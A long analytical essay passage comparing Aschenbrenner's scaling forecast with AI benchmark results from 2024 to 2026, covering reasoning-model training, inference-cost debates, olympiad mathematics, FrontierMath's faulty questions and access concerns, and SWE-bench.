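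Humanity's Last Exam lasted longer than GPQA by the "generation or two" standard. *ReThinker* reports that human experts average above 90%, but nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects, so at best this figure describes specialists working in their own fields. In February 2026, more than a year after o1, models still scored less than half that. The slower progress hardly counts against Aschenbrenner's forecast, which covered only GPQA, because the new exam contains questions chosen because models of late 2024 failed them.

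Progress on the two tests looks more similar in odds than in percentage points. Between o1 and the best models of February 2026, the odds of a right answer rose about sevenfold on both, as scores went from 8% to 38% on the exam and from 76% to 95% on GPQA. If the odds doubled with each OOM of effective compute, as on the imaginary test in the previous section, a sevenfold rise would take almost 3 OOMs. Aschenbrenner's rate of 1 OOM a year gives a little over 1 for those fourteen months. Nobody has measured how much the odds rise with each OOM on either test, but unless the increase is much more than a doubling, something beyond hardware and algorithms contributed a lot.

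### How OpenAI and DeepSeek trained reasoning models

The obvious candidate explanation is reinforcement learning (RL) on long chains of reasoning. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, but according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, it attributes most of the gains in its o-series to longer chains of reasoning and to RL that improves them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, in a paper by Guo and colleagues that is detailed enough to follow step by step.

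They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had gone through pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens and nothing else. At each training step they gave it 32 questions whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a single number as its solution or a coding task with test cases. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for putting its reasoning and its final answer in the required places. The training program then scored each answer against the others in its group:

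advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update makes tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. It also limits the gain from changing any token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignoring the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. Pretraining therefore has to produce a model that sometimes solves a problem before RL can make those successes more frequent.

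This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, producing about 5.3 million answers. It saw no worked solutions and got no reward for length. R1, the version DeepSeek meant for general use, needed more stages: training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more RL, supervised training on about 800,000 examples, and a last round of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

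Guo and colleagues tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 questions a year for strong American high-school students. The model started at 15.6%. They reported a final score of 71.0% in the first version of their paper and 77.9% in the revised version. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the earlier figure. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%.

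The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% involved no new pretraining. The RL used about 101,000 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek had reported about 2.8 million for training V3, so it added less than 4%, or under 0.02 OOMs. On a curve where the odds double with each OOM, the same rise corresponds to about 4 OOMs of pretraining.

That comparison overstates the gain from RL, because the starting point was a raw text predictor that had never learned to answer questions. V3 with ordinary post-training scored 39.2% on the same test. From that baseline, long reasoning was worth about 2.5 OOMs on the same curve, still far more than the extra compute would explain. This estimate also depends on a test of 30 questions and on a slope that nobody has established for that test.

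### Why longer answers score higher

A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes. A problem that takes fifty steps, each depending on the last, can't be solved within the computation for a single token, so a model that has to answer at once is mostly guessing. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results, and lets it check a step and start again.

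R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and became frequent after about step 8,000. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, since longer answers contain more words of every kind. The researchers also doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both the score and the average length jumped at that point, so part of the improvement depended on a setting the team controlled.

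When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for RL and one against test-time compute. Accuracy rose smoothly on both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, so outsiders could see that more compute helped but couldn't work out how much a given multiple of compute raised accuracy.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that DeepSeek had not reproduced the second graph, because it did not control how long R1 worked on each problem. A group from Stanford and the University of Washington then reproduced it with a model called s1. They made s1 by training an existing model further on a small set of hard problems, which took about seven GPU-hours and cost a few tens of dollars. To shorten its reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it. To lengthen it, they blocked that marker and added the word "Wait", and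 the model kept reasoning. Accuracy rose as they allowed more reasoning. Because the model stayed the same throughout, the extra tokens alone account for the gain.

Longer reasoning can stop improving a model's score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports tests of a small, 32-billion-parameter version of R1 on the 60 questions of AIME 2024 and 2025. The model scored 28.2% with 500 tokens per question and 37.8% with 2,000. Its score peaked at 12,000 tokens and did not improve with more, up to the limit of 16,000. Aschenbrenner's hypothetical of millions of tokens of useful reasoning required models that could keep improving over much longer reasoning than this one, and training can extend the length at which a model stops gaining.

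### GPT-4.5 against o1 and o3-mini

OpenAI also tried the older approach of scaling up pretraining. In January 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that no models much larger than GPT-4 had appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the next month, with far more pretraining compute than GPT-4 but no training for long reasoning. The table compares it with two reasoning models from around the same time and with GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions on obscure subjects.

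| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53.6% | 71.4% | 75.7% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 79.2% | 87.3% |
| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

The o1 figures are the official ones that Guo and colleagues list, and the others are from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4.5.

Reasoning models scored far higher than other models on mathematics, but the gap on science was small. GPT-4.5, which does no long reasoning, came within about 4 points of o1 on GPQA. GPQA tests knowledge as well as deduction, and more pretraining seems to have given GPT-4.5 more knowledge. The role of knowledge is clearer on SimpleQA, where reasoning cannot recover a fact the model never learned and the small o3-mini did very badly.

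GPT-4.5 gained 18 points on GPQA and 27 on AIME over GPT-4o, which would have looked like excellent progress a year earlier, so it wasn't evidence that pretraining had stopped working. It disappointed people because RL had by then become a much cheaper way to gain more on the tests they were watching. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $4.40 for o3-mini.

The contrast is also weak evidence about what happens when a developer combines the two. RL amplifies solutions that the pretrained model already finds occasionally, so a better pretrained model should give it more solutions to build on. DeepSeek's small models provide some support for this. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* notes that small models that learned from R1's worked answers did better than small models that went through the same RL themselves. The large model had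 found solutions that the small ones could not easily discover alone.

### The audit of June 2025

An audit of the essay's inputs, using public data up to June 2025, found that training compute was growing roughly as Aschenbrenner had forecast, though unevenly from model to model. It grew from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 by half an order of magnitude a year.

| Model | Training compute relative to the essay's line |
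|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs below |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 0.24 OOMs below |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (still in training) | 0.76 OOMs below, or close to the line on a fuller count of operations |
| Grok 3 | about 0.4 OOMs above |

At half an OOM a year, a shortfall of 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs is a delay of about five to twelve months. Most of these figures are rough because the companies don't publish their training compute, and the audit calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. xAI was spending heavily to catch up, which may explain Grok 3. The largest single training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with the roughly 300,000 the essay implied, although total investment in AI was on schedule.

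The audit estimated that algorithmic progress added 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year, close to the essay's half an OOM. It multiplied together the savings that researchers had reported for separate techniques, with cautious discounts. Outsiders don't know which of these techniques the leading labs use or how much their gains overlap, so the agreement is weak support for the essay's figure. For unhobbling, the audit estimated 0.56 OOMs a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, and judged this close to a forecast of half an OOM. Aschenbrenner had given no yearly rate for unhobbling, so this part of the audit could hardly have contradicted him.

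If these estimates are roughly right, scores on science and mathematics rose fastest while the compute of several leading models was below his line. That makes it hard to attribute the surge of late 2024 and 2025 to hardware.

### Whether test-time spending can keep paying for gains

Reasoning models also shifted compute from training to test time, where it is needed again for every question. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of the improvement from reasoning models came from this test-time compute.

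He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it started from. For each test he plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote and read off the score it would get if its answers were as long as the older model's. He called the gain at equal length the RL boost and attributed the rest of the gain to longer answers.

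| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice version of AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH were about thirty times as long as the older model's. Scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each equal gain required multiplying the tokens by the same factor. A developer can keep raising scores this way for a while, but the cost grows exponentially.

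Ord's numbers come from one pair of models, and he assumes the link between them. He also divides up costs rather than causes. The older model could not have used thirty times as many tokens productively, and its successor could only because of RL. Without RL, most of the 28 points would not have been available at any price. His split therefore shows that the gains came with a running cost, which matters for how widely people can use them, but it doesn't show that RL was unimportant.

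Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA and about twelvefold on a mathematics test. Over the same period, the cost of reaching the record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and wrote longer answers.

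Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant spending. On GPQA, the odds of a right answer grew about 3.7-fold a year among the best-value models, but only about twofold after adjusting for cost. On this measure, about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. Among the seven models that set successive records, the adjustment made no difference. This seems to contradict the first result, but seven models are too few to settle the question. On mathematics, the adjustment had little effect. They suggest that reinforcement learning had raised those scores without directly raising the cost of an answer.

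Epoch AI similarly replies to Ord that the burden is real but temporary. Developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning, and the price of a given ability drops quickly afterwards. This answers the worry about access to last year's abilities, but it is less reassuring about how long the frontier can advance if each new record costs several times more than the last.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a different objection. AI systems now take on longer tasks, which require more tokens just as they take a person more hours. On this view, the relevant measure is the AI's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. If that share stays constant, a rising total cost is not a problem. Gains would be unsustainable only if they came from raising that share towards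 100%, beyond which AI labour would not be worth buying. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Its charts use invented data, so the argument clarifies the question but does not settle it. Ord has similarly asked whether the cost of AI agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. One later calculation supports Redwood. It estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time, and that this share did not rise as models improved.

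Redwood's distinction doesn't help with GPQA, because a GPQA question is the same size in 2026 as it was in 2023, so using thirty times as many tokens on it is a thirtyfold rise relative to the human cost. But the starting cost was tiny. Gundlach and colleagues give about 8 cents as the median price of running the whole test on the best-value models. Thirty times that is $2.40 for 198 questions, less than a specialist would charge to answer one. Record-setting models cost more, but spending on this kind of task could still grow a lot before it came near the human price. Spending is much closer to that limit on tasks where the best systems already need thousands of dollars of computation for each attempt.

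## Mathematics tests, from school contests to research problems, 2024 to 2026

By September 2024, o1 could solve nearly all the problems in MATH, a test drawn from school competitions, so researchers needed harder ones. Some used the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Others asked professional mathematicians to write new problems, and by 2026 a few were testing models on questions nobody had answered.

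AI systems went from a silver-medal score at the olympiad to full marks in two years. On the hardest set of specially written problems, the best score rose from about 5% to 98% in fourteen months, although part of that rise came from corrections to the test.

### The olympiad

The IMO has six problems a year, each worth seven points, and contestants work on them in two sessions of four and a half hours. MATH problems require only a final answer, but IMO solutions must include a proof, so a program can't grade them by comparing them with an answer key. About 8% of contestants win gold.

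Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 out of 42, one point short of gold, for two specialised systems working together. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five students solved. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

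AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A version of Google's Gemini model first translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each, and trained on every proof that passed the check. The method came from AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess and Go. AlphaProof was a partial version of the self-play that Aschenbrenner had hoped for weeks earlier, limited to mathematics that people or programs had already put into formal language.

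The systems' 28 points are not comparable with a student's score, because the systems worked under easier conditions. People translated the contest problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose the problems, marked the proofs by the usual rules, so the proofs were sound.

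A year later the companies had dropped most of these concessions. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a version of Google's general model that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, the minimum for gold that year. Google had trained it further on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems. The model explored several approaches in parallel before answering.

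OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model that worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former medallists marked its proofs. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, only 26 of the 630 students scored higher, five of them with full marks. In an announcement reposted on Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and said the model used no task-specific method.

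| Year | System | Score | How it worked | Time | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Formal proofs of problems that people had translated | Up to three days | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Ordinary language | Students' limit | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Ordinary language, no tools | Students' limit | Three former medallists |
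| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | Agent built for the contest, with mathematical software | Set limit | IMO organisers |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | Large language model | Set limit | IMO organisers |

The official marks do not verify how the AI systems produced their proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, praised Google's proofs as clear and precise, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes him as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", the amount of compute or the absence of human help. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the 2025 markers recalls company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes and discussion among several coordinators.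 None of this suggests that the 2025 proofs were wrong, and anyone can check them because the companies published them, but the amount of computation and preparation used to produce them remains unverified.

The step from silver to gold was also smaller than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Both models solved the five problems he rated between 5 and 25 and missed the one he rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. In May 2025 Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models had caught up with AlphaProof.

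Epoch AI thought the main advance was reliability. Each model had one chance to submit and produced five complete proofs with no logical gaps, in a form that a program could not check. Early reasoning models learned mainly from answers that a program can mark, which left open whether they could also do well on work that a program can't mark, and this result bears on that question. The models still missed some simple arguments. On the contest's easiest problem, a person can point out in one sentence that removing a line from the side of a triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra.

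In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, each reported full marks at the IMO. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, had a set time to submit their solutions, and sent them to the IMO's organisers for marking. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited any human intervention. Dolinar confirmed Huawei's 42 points in a message that 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) reproduces.

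Huawei entered an agent built for competitions, which translated each problem into a formal representation and used software for algebra and geometry, as 钟 (2026) describes in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*. Xiaohongshu entered dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in its family, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Xiaohongshu's result is better evidence of general progress, because a company would not normally choose its lightest model to show what it can do.

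Other models had probably reached the same level. Deedy Das, an American investor, informally tested four leading AI systems on the 2026 problems and reported 42 points for each. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-assistant company Cline, describes a blind-marked comparison of eight models. The cheapest gold came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which scored 30 points for 12 cents of computing. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much, or roughly $17. DeepSeek's score came from a single run and was one point above the gold cutoff, so it could easily have fallen short. Even a near miss at that price would have been remarkable, since DeepMind's systems had needed days two years earlier.

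Compute counting had not predicted a date for this milestone. Aschenbrenner's passage on benchmarks in Situational Awareness names MATH and GPQA but not the olympiad. His school analogies suggest only that a gold medal at a contest for school students should come somewhere between GPT-4 and the doctorate-level models he expected 5 OOMs later. At 1 OOM a year, the July 2025 results came 2.3 to 2.9 OOMs after GPT-4, about halfway. That fits, but so would gold in 2024 or early 2027. The methods Wei credited also belong to unhobbling, not to the OOMs Aschenbrenner counted.

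### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and a strong student can solve them within hours. Research can take years, as mathematicians pointed out in 2025. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in late 2024, falls between the two. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, is research-level.

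All but twelve of the problems are private, which keeps their answers out of training data. A model may reason at length and run Python code, up to a limit of a million tokens. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula, and the grader compares this with the stored answer. Only the answer is graded, so a model can score by spotting a pattern that it could not prove. Problems therefore need answers that are hard to guess, and any error in a stored answer leads to wrong grades.

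AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026) puts accuracy near zero in late 2024. Early scores depended heavily on who ran the test. OpenAI's figures for o3 and o3-mini differ from Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more test-time compute, or a different selection of problems (the November 2024 set had 180 and the later one had 290).

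| Date | Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at Tier 4's launch | | about 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% | Original |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Corrected |
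| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6% | Corrected |

Tier 4 originally had 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2 points. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% by solving six, one more than its nearest rival, a lead that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* calls statistically insignificant. A second run also solved six, and the two runs together solved eight different problems. Chance and the number of attempts therefore matter on a test this small. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found that the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved 38% of Tier 4 at least once in ten attempts, the same share as the more expensive Pro version solved in one.

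In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold because newer models kept running out. It reran a selection of recent models under the new limit, but part of any gain across that date could come from the larger budget. GPT-5.4 Pro reached one of its Tier 4 answers by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Searching the literature is allowed, since researchers do it too, but this problem tested retrieval more than its author had meant it to.

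### The faulty questions

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, the total rose to 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The version that Epoch AI released on 12 June corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1 to 3 and 7 from Tier 4. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means that it missed one.

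Epoch AI had already found errors in January 2026. Its grader had been rejecting right answers to one Tier 4 problem, which five model settings had solved, and the statement of another contained a mistake. On one of the public problems, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but their answers did not match the key because the question contained an error.

Faulty problems usually lower the best models' scores most, because weaker models would have missed those problems anyway. On Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty, which leaves 29 to 31 sound ones among the 48 private problems, depending on how many of the two public ones were faulty. If no model could score on a faulty problem, the highest possible score was 60 to 65%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 right answers would then be about 60% of the sound problems, up from 38% of all 48, while GPT-5 Pro's score would rise only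 from 13% to about 20%.

That is probably an upper estimate, judging by the same calculation on Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 Pro was credited with about 145 of the 290 private problems in those tiers, and at most 172 were sound, so its adjusted score would be at least 84%. Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version three months later with 87%. The older model was probably not that close, which would mean that graders accepted some answers to faulty problems. This can happen when a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, or when an error in the question does not change the answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version and that the ranking of models stayed similar.

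The correction therefore accounts for between 0 and 22 of the 50 points separating GPT-5.4 Pro's score in March from Claude Fable 5's in June, so most of the jump looks real. But someone who plotted the original scores in spring 2026 might have seen the best models slowing down as they approached 60%, and mistaken the test's hidden ceiling for a real plateau, which would have counted against the essay.

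The review may still be biased, because reviewers who look hardest at problems where strong models disagree with the answer key will find the errors that lowered those models' scores, and are less likely to find errors that the models share. Human checking reduces this risk. GPT-6 Astra's score of 40 out of 41 also suggests that few wrong answers remain in Tier 4, because a model that reasons correctly can't match a key with many errors that often.

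Even after this allowance, the pace is hard to reconcile with a steady gain per OOM. If GPT-5.4 Pro's true score was between 38% and 60%, its odds of a right answer were between 0.6 and 1.5. GPT-6 Astra's odds, six months later, were 40. On a curve where the odds double with each OOM, that gain would take about 5 or 6 OOMs, whereas the essay's rates for hardware and algorithms give half an OOM in six months. One more miss would halve Astra's odds and lower this estimate by about one OOM. The assumed slope is also probably too gentle for this test. Tier 4's problems were meant to be similar in difficulty and all very hard, so a model that can solve some of them may soon solve most. Scores on such a test stay low for a long time and then rise steeply, even if ability grows evenly.

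### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to much of it. According to Epoch AI, in March 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest so that it could compare the two groups. OpenAI's models set several of the records, and its access means it could train on the problems, deliberately or by accident.

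| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems whose solutions Epoch AI held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The gap on Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction that cheating would produce. The gap on Tier 4 is larger and in the opposite direction, with 7 of 28 problems solved against 11 of 20. Epoch AI calls neither difference statistically significant. By an exact test, a gap as large as the one on Tier 4 would arise by chance in about one in fifteen comparisons, so it more likely reflects an uneven split of difficulty than anything OpenAI did.

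Tier 4 is the better check because OpenAI had not seen the held-back problems. For Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had every question and lacked only some of the solutions, which it could have paid mathematicians to work out. GPT-5 Pro showed the same pattern on Tier 4 in 2025, when five of the eight problems it solved were among the 20 that OpenAI did not have.

Anthropic's results are stronger evidence. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 although Anthropic has no access to the private problems, above the 83% that OpenAI reported for its own GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparison published with *GPT-6 Astra*. Privileged access might still explain a few points of Astra's lead, but a model could clearly get most of the way to the top score without it.

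### FrontierMath Erdős

With Tier 4 nearly exhausted, Epoch AI moved to problems without known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that the twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. He included only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

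The choice of problems matters because the catalogue of Erdős problems is very uneven. Bloom himself had objected to using it as a test, since many of the problems that AI solved were obscure, forgotten by mathematicians, and needed only small changes to known techniques. In one earlier project, an AI system resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. Those nine covered seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously solved.

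Earlier tests with open problems mostly asked for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with a certain property, but most open questions in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement. FrontierMath Erdős requires the model to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. An independent program checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture from the standard axioms. Unlike FrontierMath, the test has no answer key that could contain errors, and a lucky guess gets no credit. A model also can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist when it was trained.

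Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models could run code and search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access or human guidance. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

The run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per conjecture resolved. The budget was inexact because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. The software used an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones, so Astra's failed attempts cost more than $500 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and did not count a third conjecture, which Astra had disproved for $405.

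The third result, the most striking, concerns collections of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) work, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. In 1931, Erdős began asking whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the answer is no, because for any fraction, however small, some collection has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

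A score of two against zero on 68 tasks is a small difference, but the repeated runs are more convincing. Astra disproved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 each, and proved the other in all four. With larger budgets and more attempts, it resolved five conjectures in total, at a cost of over $220,000. The three additional conjectures took about $200,000 of extra spending, and 172 completed attempts on 56 others produced no solutions. More test-time compute found more solutions, but each additional one cost much more.

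The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially when the argument depends on known theorems that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. Results from outside the test give some support to the idea that the $300 limit is low. By 29 October 2026, according to the results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Those solutions were not limited to the test's budget or single attempt, so the quarter solved in two months is not comparable with the 3% score.

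In the same month, the same model scored 98% on problems that mathematicians had written to be answerable and 3% on problems they had failed to solve. An S-curve fitted to scores on either test would predict almost nothing about scores on the other. Even a perfect score on the 68 conjectures would not show whether a model can choose research questions, because Bloom had already chosen them. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial intermediate statements should be is often much harder than proving them.

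## Programming tests, 2023 to 2026

A computer can check a program almost as easily as a proof in Lean, by running it and comparing the result with the expected one. The same check can supply the reward in RL.

The top score on SWE-bench, the best-known programming test, was about 2% in October 2023. By September 2026, the top score on a cleaned-up version had reached 97%. At first, most of the gain came from better harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and lets it make repeated attempts. Later gains came mainly from better models. Faulty questions and leaked answers make the most recent gains hard to interpret.

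### How SWE-bench works

Older programming tests asked for one short function. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from real repair work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept the accepted requests that fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

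The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch, which is a list of edits. The grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other set passes on the old code and must still pass, so a model gets no credit for a fix that breaks another feature. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

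The average bug report has 195 words, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The human fix typically changes 33 lines in one or two of those files, so finding the right place is much of the difficulty.

### What the harness added

In the first experiments, a search program picked files that seemed related to the bug report, and the model wrote its patch in one go without being able to explore the code itself. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31%. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly the files that the human fix had changed, Claude 2 still solved only 4.8%, so poor search accounted for a small part of the failures.

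In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, an agent that could open files, run code and correct its own mistakes for up to 45 minutes. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) reports that Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen tasks, or 13.9%. Aschenbrenner used Devin as an example of unhobbling, writing that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% and that Devin's harness raised this to between 14% and 23%.

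The 2% in that comparison was actually Claude 2's score, and the 23% came from a separate run on 100 tasks in which Devin could see the normally hidden tests. Cognition warns that the 23% is not comparable with other results. It also did not name the model inside Devin, so the rise from 2% to 14% may partly reflect a change of model.

GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained tasks, offer a cleaner comparison and support his point better than his own figures do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early search-and-paste harness and 28.3% with the best harness available. The odds of success rose 14-fold without any new training. If the odds doubled with each OOM of effective compute, the better harness would be worth almost 4 OOMs, though nobody has measured that rate on this test.

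### Better models in the same harness

OpenAI's announcement also introduced SWE-bench Verified, a new version of the test with 500 tasks. OpenAI had found that some of the original tasks were close to impossible, so it hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each one, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68% of the tasks, mostly because the hidden tests could reject a correct fix or the bug report was too vague. OpenAI chose the 500 from the remainder.

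GPT-4o's best score with a publicly available harness was 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase came from easier tasks, since fewer than 10% of the new set would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with about 22% of the old set. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

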